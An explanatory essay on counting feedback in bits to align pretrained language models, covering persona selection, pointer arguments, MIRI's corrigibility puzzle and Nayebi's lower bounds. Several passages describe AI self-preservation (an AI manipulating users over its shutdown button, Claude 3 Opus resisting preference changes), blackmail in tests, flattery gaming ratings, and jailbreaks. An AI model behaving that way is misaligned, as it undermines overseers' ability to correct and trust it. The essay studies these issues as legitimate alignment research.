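# How many bits of feedback it takes to point a pretrained model at a goal

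## What it means to count feedback in bits

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, first trains on trillions of words of text. Its developers then train it further on a much smaller set of examples, ratings and scores that convey how they want it to behave. One argument for AI risk is that this feedback carries too little information to determine the model's goal, because many different goals would have earned the same ratings and the developers do not control which one the model learns. The reply is that a model trained on much of what people have written already represents concepts such as honesty and harm, so feedback only has to pick out the right one, which may take very little information.

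Both sides count in bits, and they often count different things.

### Where the feedback comes in

*Pretraining* is the first and largest training phase. Software splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives more probability to the token that comes next. The result is a *base model*, which will continue almost any text in almost any voice. *Post-training* is all later training that shapes behaviour. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a typical recipe. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek pretrained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, trained copies of it on worked examples from separate fields such as mathematics and coding, improved each copy by reinforcement learning, and then trained a single model to imitate all the copies.

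Feedback comes in several kinds. Demonstrations are examples of good answers, which the model trains to predict token by token, as in pretraining. The model trains on documents the same way, but they describe how an AI behaves instead of showing it answering someone. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude models on data that included 14 million tokens of fictional stories about AIs that act in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

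In a preference comparison, a person or another model marks the better of two answers. Developers usually fit a separate reward model to many such choices and then train the main model to score well on it. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert (2025) traces its roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Other rewards come directly from checking the work. The model makes a complete attempt at a task, called an *episode*, and usually receives one number at the end. The essay *bits per sample* gives the example of a coding problem, where the model may produce tens of thousands of tokens before the tests return a single result.

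### Bits and priors

A *bit* is the information that halves the number of equally likely possibilities. If someone has picked one of 1,024 cards, a well-chosen yes-or-no question leaves 512 possibilities, a second leaves 256, and ten leave one. In general, picking one of N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits, and log₂ 1,024 is 10. Doubling the number of options adds only one bit, so picking from a million options takes about 20 bits and picking from a billion takes about 30.

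Options are rarely equally likely. The *prior* is the probability a learner gives an option before the feedback arrives, and picking an option with prior p takes −log₂ p bits. An option with prior 1/8 therefore takes 3 bits, no matter how many other options share the remaining 7/8. When all N options are equally likely, p is 1/N and the formula gives log₂ N again. Information theorists call this quantity self-information. Its average over all the options, weighted by their probabilities, is the entropy, which is the lowest average message length needed to tell someone which option came up.

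Three bits are enough to identify a concept with a prior of 1/8 when the answers contain no noise. Most feedback is noisy, and then it is easier to think in odds. A prior of 1/8 means odds of 1 to 7. Evidence worth 3 bits multiplies the odds by 8 and brings them to 8 to 7, slightly better than even. Another 10 bits would bring them to more than 1,000 to 1. So even in the most favorable case, being fairly sure of a concept takes several times as many bits as naming it.

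A language model's prior describes which behaviours the pretrained network and the training method together make likely, and researchers have to infer it from experiments. The 1/8 above is an assumed value. Much of the dispute is about what the real number would be for a goal that people would be happy to see a powerful system pursue.

### Short messages to a well-informed receiver

When a goal does not come from a ready-made list, the natural measure is *description length*, the number of bits in the shortest program that produces or specifies a thing. A million alternating zeros and ones have a very short description, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have none much shorter than the record of the tosses. *Conditional description length* is the same measure when the program can also use a given model's weights.

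People save bits every day by relying on what the listener already knows. Someone can text his sister "Same place as last Christmas, an hour earlier", which is 45 characters, or 360 bits at 8 bits each, and she will get to the right restaurant at the right time. A stranger would need the address, the date, the hour and probably some account of who will be there. The message can be short because the sister remembers the rest, but if she remembers a different Christmas, she will go to the wrong restaurant.

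*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a definition for language models. The complexity of a task T at performance δ, written C(T_δ), is the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on it. If the program can use a model with weights θ, the complexity becomes C(T_δ | θ), and the difference between the two is the information the model contains about the task. For example, a program written from scratch to solve 90 per cent of grade-school mathematics problems has to encode how to understand English as well as how to do arithmetic. A program that can call a pretrained model may need little more than some examples or an instruction, and the paper found that on some tasks a few kilobytes or less were enough to perform well. In this debate, a *pointer* is a short specification that picks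 out a concept the model already represents.

The shortest program can't be computed in general, so every measured length is an upper bound. The length also depends on the programming language. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) recall in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that changing the language shifts every description length by at most a fixed constant. That constant is negligible for a file of several gigabytes, but it can be much larger than a pointer of 3 or 10 bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues, for instance, exclude all Python libraries from the program's length. Very small bit counts therefore only make sense relative to an agreed codebook. Here the codebook is the prior, and an efficient code gives an option with prior probability p a codeword of about −log₂ p bits.

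*From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility*, a LessWrong post, presents proofs that humans and an AI must exchange a minimum number of bits to agree on a set of objectives, and that this minimum grows with the number of objectives. One commenter suggested that human values might be complex and fragile yet almost entirely deducible from the pretraining data, given the right pointer, in which case developers would only have to supply the pointer. Another objected that a pointer is a compressed index into a large space of hypotheses, so pretraining must already have supplied the missing bits. The first commenter agreed ("Obviously so") and added that some bits are much easier to obtain than others.

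Both are correct as ways of counting bits. The description of the goal given the pretrained model is short because the model is enormous. Counting bits doesn't settle whether the model learned the right thing in pretraining.

### Thirty trillion tokens

Pretraining bits are plentiful. DeepSeek trained its largest V4 model on 33 trillion tokens, and the LessWrong commenter estimated that 30 trillion tokens contain roughly 10¹⁵ bits. Naming one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes between 16 and 17 bits, so 30 trillion tokens take about 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, which rounds up to 10¹⁵.

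A model learns far less than that, partly because text is predictable. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the most a model can learn from each token falls from 16 bits to about 11 once the model has learned how common each token is, and to about 3 for most of training, when it can predict much of what comes next from context. At 3 bits per token, 30 trillion tokens come to about 10¹⁴ bits.

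Much of what remains is noise. A file of randomly generated passwords contains many bits but nothing to learn. Finzi and colleagues separate structure from noise by looking for the program that best compresses a dataset within a fixed amount of computation. The length of the program measures the structure in the data, and whatever the program still fails to predict counts as random. They estimated that structure was a tiny fraction of the information in web text, chess games and small images, though text had the most. Over 99 per cent of the information in the images was random detail such as exact pixel values.

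Storage sets another limit. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random strings, which offer no patterns to exploit, and found that the models retained about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that held for DeepSeek's 1.6 trillion parameters, the model could store about 6 × 10¹² bits, or roughly 1 per cent of the raw total. This extrapolation is very uncertain, because the largest model they trained had 1.5 billion parameters and a simpler architecture. Their figure also weakens a check in the Oxford analysis, which supports its estimate of 3 bits per token by assuming that GPT-4 can store about 30 bits per parameter. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the same check would give less than half a bit per token. Factual knowledge takes up even less storage. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates that English Wikipedia and a collection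 of textbooks, 20.5 billion words together, contain fewer than 14 billion bits of it.

Bits also differ in how relevant they are to the task. Most pretraining bits concern details like the exact wording of a forum comment. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an explicitly speculative blog post, argues that reinforcement learning works mainly because all of the very few bits that rewards carry concern the task.

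The gap is still large, since a million preference comparisons carry at most a million bits, while the weights of a large model hold trillions. But the 10¹⁵ bits of pretraining text count everything in the text, including noise, whereas people made the preference judgements for a purpose. The ratio of 10¹⁵ to a million is therefore a poor guide to whether those judgements are enough to point the model at a goal.

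### Signal, pointer and search

Suppose a reader wants one book from a library of 1,024. Writing down its shelf number takes 10 bits. If the reader doesn't know the number and can only nod or shake her head at each book the librarian brings, the librarian will fetch about 500 books on average before the reader nods. Each answer can carry up to one bit, but a shake of the head at the first book carries only about a thousandth of a bit, because it was nearly certain. And if the reader nods at any of four books on the same subject, her answers can't distinguish between those four, so two of the 10 bits will still be missing no matter how many books the librarian brings.

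The debate about feedback often runs together the three quantities in this story.

**The bits a feedback signal carries**, which are the reader's answers, limit how much the model can learn from feedback about what its developers want. A pass-or-fail reward, for example, carries at most 1 bit per episode. The true amount is lower when the answers are predictable or when rival goals would earn the same answer. They don't limit how much the model can change. Finzi and colleagues point to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess from the rules and games against itself, and finished with megabytes of information about chess in its weights. Computation produced that information, and none of it concerned what anybody wanted beyond winning.

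**The bits needed to write a pointer down** are the conditional description length of the goal given the model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure this length for ordinary tasks, and they explicitly count the final program, not the procedure that found it. That suits their question, but a full account of what it takes to give a model a goal must also include the search for that program.

**The bits needed to find the right pointer** are all the feedback used before training settles on it. Their number depends on the prior and on how the search goes. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) contains a theorem about a simplified model pretrained on data in which only a fraction p of the examples contained the right kind of worked reasoning. The number of reinforcement learning rounds it then needs grows only with log((1 − p)/p), the logarithm of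 the odds against that behaviour. This is similar to the small number of bits needed to write a pointer, but each round consists of many attempts, and a behaviour that turns up once in 1,000 attempts needs about 1,000 attempts before there is a success to reward.

Experiments show the same dependence. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a base model with 7 billion parameters that initially produced the target behaviour 3.5 per cent of the time learned it after a delay. A model with 1.5 billion parameters that started at 0.3 per cent largely failed, reaching only 7 per cent even with a more detailed reward. Written as pointers, those starting rates are about 5 and 8 bits, which seems a small difference for such different results. The smaller model may also have been a worse learner, so the prior may not explain the whole gap.

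### What counts as pointing at a goal

"Pointing a model at a goal" can mean that the model represents the goal, meaning it can describe the goal and recognise cases of it. A base model may do this before it gets any feedback. Post-training can add to this representation. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) reports that post-trained versions of Llama, Meta's open models, consistently contain more information about human preferences than their base versions. But a model can represent a goal without pursuing it. Kutasov and colleagues name this as a key risk of training on documents, since a model might learn to recite its constitution without adopting it.

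The phrase can also mean that the model acts on the goal in the situations it trains on. Feedback then has to separate the intended goal from every rival goal that would make the model behave differently in those situations. Bit counts are most useful here, because each such difference can show up in a rating. Most measurements of how little it takes to adapt a model also use this meaning. Vergara-Browne and colleagues, for instance, adapt a model with mathematics problems and then test it on similar problems.

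The argument about AI risk depends on the most demanding meaning of pointing a model at a goal, which is that the goal steers the model even in situations unlike any in training. Goals that agree on every training case can lead to different behavior in those situations. The ratings carry no information about which of these goals the model has acquired, so the prior determines it. Anthropic saw a mild version of this problem after training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on invented scenarios that closely resembled a test for blackmail. The model's blackmail rate on the test fell almost to zero, but Kutasov and colleagues report that it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from those scenarios.

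## The view that feedback only has to select a concept the model already has

The view that a short pointer is enough grew out of an argument about how hard it is to write down human values. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), someone in a wheelchair can't rescue his mother from a burning building, but he has an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. The Pump can't interpret English, so he sets it to favour futures in which his mother is far from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. He could keep adding exceptions, but he also cares about her health, her state of mind and, rather less, the family dog, and he can't foresee which of his values the Pump's next solution will violate.

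Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concluded in an essay that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". A brain is finite, so a person's judgements have a finite description length, though it may be enormous. In a note he added in 2024, Yudkowsky complained that people were reading the essay as a prediction that superintelligent machines would fail to understand human values. He had meant it to show that developers would need to get such a machine to want something very complex.

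### A gigabyte or a sentence

A goal's complexity affects how much feedback it needs because it affects the goal's prior, which is the probability that the AI would end up with that goal without feedback. One LessWrong commenter on the essay explained that a process nobody steers probably penalises complicated goals. A common way to write this penalty is to give a goal G a prior of 2^(−C(G)), where C(G) is its description length in bits. Another commenter guessed that human values amount to something like a gigabyte of data, or 8 billion bits. Feedback would then have to provide roughly 8 billion bits, but a million preference comparisons provide at most a million.

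People who think a pointer is enough can accept the gigabyte. They dispute the starting point, because post-training starts from a network that has already read a large share of what people have written. If θ stands for that network's weights, their claim is an inequality:

C(G | θ) ≪ C(G)

A goal may take billions of bits to describe from scratch but very few to specify to a model that already has the relevant concepts. If training also favours goals that are simple for the pretrained network, the prior on a goal G becomes something like 2^(−C(G | θ)), where C(G | θ) is the number of bits needed to specify G given the network's weights θ. A goal that takes 30 bits to specify then has a prior of about one in a billion, and a few dozen well-chosen comparisons could be enough to select it.

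The goal itself can still be complex. One commenter guessed that a model has only one direction, or very few, for "elephant" in its internal activations. If so, a single 16-bit number can strengthen or weaken the concept, but 16 bits could never convey what an elephant is to a system that lacked it.

### Alignment by default

Pointing to human values can take many bits even when a model predicts people perfectly. John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) imagines a simulation of every molecule in a group of humans. The simulation contains their values somewhere, since it predicts everything they do. But a programmer who wanted to use those values as a goal would have to specify which patterns among the molecules amount to valuing something, so C(G | θ) would be large even though θ left nothing out. Wentworth concluded that a model learns human values as it gains predictive power, and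 that the hard part is pointing to them.

A molecular simulation of a forest likewise has no simple internal representation of trees. Yet neural networks trained only to predict do end up with one, such as a single neuron or one direction in the activations of a few neurons. Wentworth noted that this happens across a range of architectures and datasets, so he looked for the cause in the concept of a tree itself.

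He proposed that "tree" is a *natural abstraction*, meaning a summary of the information about an object that matters far away from it. The tree's height makes a difference to someone across the field, but the exact position of a molecule in the trunk does not, because random motion in the air between them wipes out its effect. A network with limited capacity performs best if it keeps such summaries and drops the rest, so different networks should learn similar ones.

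Wentworth expected "human" to be a natural abstraction in the same way, with human values as one of its properties, much as a branching pattern is a property of trees. He didn't see a problem in values being a messy product of evolution, because trees are too. He gave about a 70 per cent chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple embedding of human values.

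In the second half of the argument, developers collect feedback data on what people want and use it to train a system that can draw on the predictive network. The data is only a stand-in for human values, but the network's existing representation of those values will fit it well, and training may lead the system to use that representation. Wentworth gave this step a 10 to 20 per cent chance of working, assuming the first had succeeded, partly because the system might learn to model the data-collection process instead.

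Multiplying the probabilities of the two steps gives 7 to 14 per cent. Wentworth put the chance of the whole path working at about 10 per cent in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term, when AIs design their successors. So he thought success was unlikely even in this early statement of the view, and most of his doubt was about the feedback, not about whether the model would have the concept. The path appealed to him because an AI that pursued a basically correct model of human values could safely help to build the next one, although nobody would know for certain that they had such an AI.

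Wentworth later said that the post had explained its first step badly. He endorsed the claim that the *inputs* to human values, the things in the world that people care about, are natural abstractions. He was agnostic about whether "human values" are themselves a natural abstraction, and thought niceness and cooperation were better candidates. His 70 per cent estimate was for the claim about inputs, and he had since raised it to at least 85 per cent.

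That correction makes the pointer longer. Two people can share the concept of liberty and disagree about how much security to give up for it, and a model that represents both still needs feedback on how to weigh them. Ranking 20 such things by importance, with no idea of the order in advance, takes log₂(20!), or about 61 bits. Real trade-offs also depend on circumstances, so the true figure is probably much higher, though it could still be tiny compared with a gigabyte.

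A commenter who discussed the point with him thought a weaker claim was enough. Most alien civilisations would have the concept of a sphere, but few would think of the shape of a human body until they met humans, after which they would need a shorthand for it. Human values could be similar. A language model has trained on trillions of words written by humans, so it may have a compact representation of what they mean by their values, even if no other kind of mind would invent one.

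### Asking the model what is good

By 2023, these ideas could be tested on OpenAI's GPT-4, which gave sensible answers to ethical questions. Matthew Barnett argued on LessWrong that MIRI's researchers should therefore consider alignment easier than they had before. He was discussing the problem of pinpointing valuable outcomes and telling them apart from bad ones, which MIRI called the value identification problem.

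Barnett distinguished between understanding what people value and reporting it, because a programmer can't use a system's understanding if the system lies about it or stays silent. GPT-4 gave its verdicts openly, in text, and Barnett judged them about as good as an average person's. He expected that developers would soon be able to describe an outcome to a later model, ask whether it was good, and treat the answers as an adequate "human value function".

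Barnett compared this with a 2017 talk by Nate Soares of MIRI. Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, because the instructions leave out everything else Mickey cares about. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI. Barnett didn't expect near-future systems to fail dramatically at anything like the cauldron task. He thought it unreasonable to require better moral judgement from them than an ordinary person's, and pointed out that Yudkowsky's essay on wishes had been about the judgements its reader would make.

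Barnett argued that having a value function makes it easier to get an AI to care about human values. In his view, developers no longer have to get the AI to care about something that takes a gigabyte to describe, only about one particular function that already exists and that a program can call by name. He did not argue that GPT-4 cares about human values, and he accepted that having a value function doesn't make an AI care about it.

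A commenter summarized this as a program with one instruction, to "call GPT and ask it what's good", which takes very few bits. Barnett called the summary reasonably accurate. Such a program might take 100 characters of Python, or 800 bits, which is a ten-millionth of the gigabyte.

A critic pointed out that a program that dials a random phone number and asks a stranger would be just as short. Barnett's defenders answered that the stranger would know little about the decision, think more slowly than the AI, and be unable to advise on every choice it made. A language model inside the AI shares its understanding of the situation and works at its speed.

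The defenders also thought the older arguments were about a different kind of machine. People had imagined an AI built from general reasoning parts, which would work out what humans value only once it was running. Its builders would have had to specify its goal beforehand, before it had any concepts to point at. A language model already has the concepts before anyone chooses its goal. I don't see how pointing at a concept could work unless the concept came first, though researchers at MIRI reply that the hard part was always making an AI care about what humans value.

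### Instructions as pointers

Barnett's program consults a model about outcomes, but an instruction can also tell the model how to act. A LessWrong commenter proposed the instruction "make the same decisions that humans would collectively want you to make" as an easier target than Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what humans would collectively want if they were smarter, better informed and had longer to think. The commenter thought this would be enough to rule out an AI that kills everyone.

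That sentence has 71 characters, or 568 bits at 8 bits each. It is a dozen or so tokens long, which comes to about 40 bits for a trained model at about 3 bits per token.

The commenter expected it to work because a base model already adapts to its prompt. It infers what sort of person would be writing and predicts that person's words, and therefore their decisions. An instruction changes which person it predicts, without anyone first having to find the relevant concept inside the network. The commenter's practical example was Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a model judges answers against written principles and its judgements then serve as feedback. People write only a page of principles, and the model can use concepts it already has to make many thousands of judgements from it.

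A prompt's effect is also easy to disturb. The commenter called this the biggest problem with the proposal, since any text the model reads while working might shift it towards a different character, which is how many jailbreaks work. The commenter suggested locating the relevant concepts inside the network after all, and checking that the model is still using them.

*Alignment is Proven Tractable* argues that much, if not all, of the thinking about AI risk relied on the premise that nobody could convey their values to a computer, and that the success of plain-language instructions has made this premise false. That is hard to dispute for everyday requests. But the claim about earlier thinking is too sweeping, because Wentworth assumed in 2020 that a predictive model would probably contain human values and still gave alignment by default only a 10 per cent chance. The essay does not say the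 alignment problem is solved.

### Choosing a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) turned the idea of selection into a theory of post-training. To show what prediction requires, they gave the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a story about Linda, who wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants the same job. To continue the story plausibly, the model had to keep track of what each character wanted and knew. A *persona* is a character that a model has learned to simulate in this way, and the "Assistant" is the persona that answers users.

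A prompt can bring out a rough version of the Assistant before any post-training. Anthropic researchers did this in 2021 by showing a base model 14 sample conversations with a helpful assistant. Post-training makes the change permanent by adjusting the weights.

As *The Persona Selection Model* formally states it, pretraining gives the model a probability distribution over personas, and post-training updates that distribution. Each training pair consists of an input x and an answer y. Personas who would have given answer y gain weight, and personas who would have answered differently lose it. For an ideal Bayesian learner, the weight of a persona c after n pairs is

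P(c | data) ∝ P(c) × P(y₁ | x₁, c) × … × P(yₙ | xₙ, c)

Suppose the developers want a frank and careful adviser, and this persona has a prior probability of 1/1,000. They pick awkward questions, on which the adviser would give the training answer 80 per cent of the time and every other persona would give it 20 per cent of the time. Each question-and-answer pair then multiplies the odds in the adviser's favour by 4, which is 2 bits of evidence. These probabilities are made up, but the same arithmetic applies to others.

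| Training pairs | Bits of evidence | Odds for the adviser | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 2 | 4 to 999 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 6 | 64 to 999 | 6% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 to 999 | 51% |
| 7 | 14 | 16,384 to 999 | 94% |
| 10 | 20 | 1,048,576 to 999 | 99.9% |

Ten pairs, which provide 20 bits, take the adviser from very unlikely to almost certain. About half of that evidence offsets the low prior, and the rest raises the probability from about even to almost certain. Even with a prior of one in a billion, only 20 pairs would be needed. Questions that distinguish the adviser less clearly from everyone else require many more pairs. If the adviser gave the training answer 55 per cent of the time and everyone else 50 per cent, each pair would provide 0.14 bits, and reaching the original 20 bits would take about 145 pairs.

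Real networks are not ideal Bayesian learners, and Marks and colleagues consider the strictest version of the theory, that fine-tuning simply conditions the base model's predictions on new evidence, somewhat too strong. They allow that post-training also teaches new skills, such as the syntax Claude uses to call software tools, which no character in the pretraining text would know. They also expect post-training to produce a distribution over characters rather than a single, fixed one, and a prompt can update that distribution further. If someone fills a prompt with examples of the Assistant complying with harmful requests, they provide strong evidence that it complies with everything.

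Proponents of this view give several reasons to expect training to reuse personas instead of building a goal-directed system from nothing. Pretraining has already taught the model to simulate agents flexibly, with all sorts of aims. Post-training consists almost entirely of conversations in which the model is meant to behave as a helpful, knowledgeable person might. Deep learning also probably favours adapting what is already there, much as evolution turned the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. The theory also accounts for experiments in which narrow training changes a model's character far more widely.

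However, networks that start from random weights have learned superhuman chess and Go by reinforcement learning, so training can create goal-directed behaviour without a persona. More post-training gives this more opportunity to happen. Marks and colleagues did not have the impression that the theory became less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they thought it might in future. In its shorter announcement, *The persona selection model*, Anthropic is confident that persona selection is an important part of how current assistants behave, but less confident that it explains everything or will continue to hold.

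### What has to be true

Feedback can select a concept only if the model already has it. *LLMs Roleplay Characters* points out that the first proper chatbot had no training data about the Assistant persona it was supposed to play, only about fictional robots and computers that behaved quite differently. Later models were trained on a great deal of text about chatbots, but some of the traits developers want are still rare in human writing. Marks and colleagues mention comfort with being switched off or modified, and the ability to coordinate with many copies of oneself.

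The first of these is close to what alignment researchers call corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let its creator change its preferences. According to *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution*, the researchers who coined the term believed that corrigibility was desirable but unnatural, and that even specifying it would take more theoretical progress. Developers can write a missing character into the training data, as Anthropic has done with its stories about well-behaved AIs. But they then have to describe the character, which can take far more bits than pointing to one the model already has.

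The concept's prior probability also can't be too small, and the minimum depends on the kind of feedback. Demonstrations show the model the right answer, so under the table's assumptions 20 of them are enough to select even a persona with a prior of one in a billion. Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model already does, so it would need about a billion attempts to come across that persona once. This is a good reason to use demonstrations first, provided the developers can produce the right answers themselves.

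Finally, the feedback has to favour the intended concept over similar ones. Suppose the example also includes a flatterer, with a prior of 4/1,000, who has learned what the developers like to hear and would answer each training question exactly as the frank adviser would. After ten pairs, the flatterer has about 80 per cent of the probability and the adviser about 20 per cent. A thousand more pairs of the same kind would leave the odds at 4 to 1.

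## The view that a short pointer still leaves the hard part undone

Critics of the pointer view make three separate arguments, each of which could hold even if a language model could describe everything people care about. The first is that a system can know what is good without wanting it. The second is that a pointer is short only because the rest of the description is already in the model, and those bits had to come from somewhere. The third is that a short pointer may exist without anyone being able to identify it.

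### Knowing what people value and wanting it

When Barnett argued that GPT-4's moral judgement should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic, Soares replied that he had never expected an AI to have trouble understanding human values. He had warned in an earlier paper on value learning that a machine might understand its designers' intentions and still not act on them. Yudkowsky compared progress on understanding to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which help but don't address the main problem. Their colleague Rob Bensinger had made the same point in 2013 about a genie that knows what people want but doesn't care.

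Soares thought that choosing something worth optimising for was less than a fifth of the alignment problem, and that most of the rest was getting an AI to aim at anything in particular.

A commenter explained that a model might have good knowledge but bad preferences because reality corrects its beliefs, and nothing similar corrects its preferences. A model that places Canberra in New Zealand will predict many true sentences badly, and pretraining will fix the mistake without any developer noticing it. A model that cares slightly more about approval than about honesty need not make such errors, and can still write good code, forecast elections and define honesty perfectly. People therefore have to supply the information about what the model should want.

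This is why MIRI doesn't think the shortness of Barnett's program, which queries a language model about what is good, settles the matter. A programmer decides what a program does, so one line is enough to make it query the model. But nobody writes the part of a trained network that determines its goals. Even if the right pointer is only 30 bits long, developers can't write those bits into the network directly. They can only train on behaviour and see what goals form.

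### One more bit

MIRI's pessimism comes partly from years of failing to solve a small version of this problem. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reprints the story from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The researchers wanted to describe an AI with a button that conveys a single bit. The AI should follow instructions until someone presses the button, then shut down cleanly.

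An AI whose only goal is to follow instructions will try to keep people away from its shutdown button, because it can't follow instructions once it has shut down. Scoring it on following instructions if nobody has pressed the button, and on shutting down if somebody has, can still give it a reason to influence whether the button is pressed. If the AI expects a score of 0.6 for following instructions and 0.9 for shutting down, it can gain 0.3 by frightening its user into pressing the button. If the scores were reversed, it would gain by preventing the press.

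The designer could rescale the scores so that the AI expects 0.6 whether or not someone presses the button. But if a setback later lowers the expected score for following instructions to 0.4, the AI again gains 0.2 by getting someone to press it. MIRI held workshops on the problem, and none of the mathematicians who came found a really good solution.

The researchers later regretted presenting this as a problem about shutdown. They wanted an AI that would "put one more bit of information into its preferences" after observing people. The AI in the example can easily learn that someone pressed the button, but because its goal is fixed, it treats the press as an event to cause or prevent rather than as the correction to its goal that its designers intended.

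The puzzle is about ideal agents that maximise a score, and MIRI's researchers admit that the world has put little effort into solving it. But they expect a similar problem with language models. They think a model trained not to resist modification would very probably lose that habit if it were made much smarter, since almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody changes it. They had predicted such resistance for more than a decade before a 2024 experiment found Claude 3 Opus resisting changes to its preferences.

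### Training acts on behaviour

The best reply is that post-training changes what a model does, as well as teaching it facts about what people want. For each training example, the algorithm calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the probability of the desired answer, then adjusts the weights to make that answer more likely. This doesn't require the model to be already disposed to do what people want. If the model has a concept of honesty that plays no part in its answers, and honest answers get more reward, then training favours changes that make the concept affect the answers.

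RogerDearnaley, an independent alignment researcher who writes on LessWrong, adds that ideal maximisers are a poor model for language models. Language models learned to act by imitating people, who are mostly decent, sometimes criminal and rarely devoted to a single aim. Reinforcement learning is a very inefficient source of bits for building entirely new behaviour, so it mostly strengthens or weakens existing human-like behaviours, or assembles something from existing parts. RogerDearnaley therefore expects human-like failures, such as trying too hard to please, to be much more common than subtle scheming.

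This makes the scarcity of feedback a reason for optimism. If rewards carry too few bits to build a good goal from nothing, they also carry too few to build an elaborate alien one. *Alignment By Default*, a Cosmos Institute essay with the same title as Wentworth's, similarly observes that developers built systems that imitate people, whereas the best-known worries assumed specified objectives or open-ended reinforcement learning from sparse rewards. How reassuring this is depends on how much reinforcement learning developers add afterwards, because computation can produce complex behaviour even when the reward contains little information about what anyone wants.

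The reply answers the claim that feedback affects only a model's knowledge, but it doesn't settle which motive the feedback strengthens. A model may behave well in a test because it cares about the right thing, or because it is playing a character who does. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* raises the second possibility for models that appear to accept correction. RogerDearnaley also accepts that Claude's usual character is only its default, and that enough prompting can bring out the patterns of psychopaths and supervillains that remain in the model.

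### How many bits agreement takes

A theorem supports the accounting argument. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) treats alignment as a conversation among N agents, some human and some artificial, about M objectives, such as honesty or privacy. Each objective gives every possible situation a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs about which situation they are in, then exchange messages and update their beliefs. They agree when every pair's expected scores on every objective differ by at most a tolerance ε, with a chance of failure below some chosen limit.

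Nayebi proves that in the worst case, any method of reaching agreement requires the agents to exchange at least on the order of

M × N² × log(1/ε) bits.

The proof in an earlier version of the paper, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), builds the bound from three parts. The logarithm comes from precision, since scores between 0 and 1 fall into about 1/ε steps of width ε, and picking one takes log₂(1/ε) bits. The N² comes from the number of pairs of agents, which is N(N − 1)/2. The M comes from the number of objectives, which can be unrelated, so agreeing about privacy doesn't help the agents agree about honesty.

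Suppose one person and one AI must agree on five objectives to within 1/1,024. There is only one pair, and each objective takes 10 bits, so the total is 50 bits. The table extends this to more objectives and a finer tolerance. It leaves out the theorem's unspecified constant factor, so only the proportions are meaningful.

| Objectives | Bits at a tolerance of 1/1,024 | Bits at a tolerance of 1/1,048,576 |
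|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| 1 million | 10 million | 20 million |

Making the tolerance about a thousand times finer only doubles the total number of bits needed. The number of objectives matters far more. A million preference comparisons would cover at most 100,000 objectives, even at the coarser tolerance.

The N² factor is the least convincing. It counts every pair of agents as a separate conversation, but if the agents all reported to one coordinator who sent back the result, the number of messages would seem to grow only in proportion to N. Nayebi also plays this factor down in a LessWrong post about the paper, because people mostly need AIs to agree with them and not with one another. Nayebi calls the number of values the more fundamental bottleneck.

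### Whether pretraining can supply those bits

In the LessWrong exchange about Nayebi's lower bound, one commenter hoped that pretraining could supply most of the bits, and another objected that a pointer is only a compressed index. The theorem supports the objection about the total, since it applies no matter when the bits arrive, but it doesn't contradict the first commenter's point that some bits are much easier to supply than others. It sets a minimum on the total communication between people and AI, and pretraining text can count as a large part of that. Developers can also influence this part. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) disputes the common assumption that pretraining produces a neutral model whose values come from later training, and reports that the way AI is described in the text can make a model more or less aligned. However, most of the text was not written to tell an AI what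 to do, so it may contain trillions of bits about how people behave but very few about the choices that only a powerful AI will face.

Nayebi proves the bound for the worst case, meaning that agreement takes this many bits for some objectives and starting beliefs. Two agents who start with the same beliefs and information already agree and need to exchange nothing. A model trained on human text has learned many of its beliefs from people, so it is probably far from the worst case on everyday questions. The theorem therefore rules out a method guaranteed to need fewer bits for every possible pair of agents, but it doesn't give a minimum for Claude or GPT-6.

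A stronger bound in the same paper shows what pretraining would have to achieve. It covers a narrower class of methods, in which no single bit can change an agent's beliefs too abruptly and the agents first settle on a shared prior. The minimum is then on the order of

M × N² × (D × ν + log(1/ε)) bits,

where D is the number of situations an objective distinguishes and ν measures how far apart the agents' priors are. For two agents, ν is the sum of the differences between the probabilities they give to each situation.

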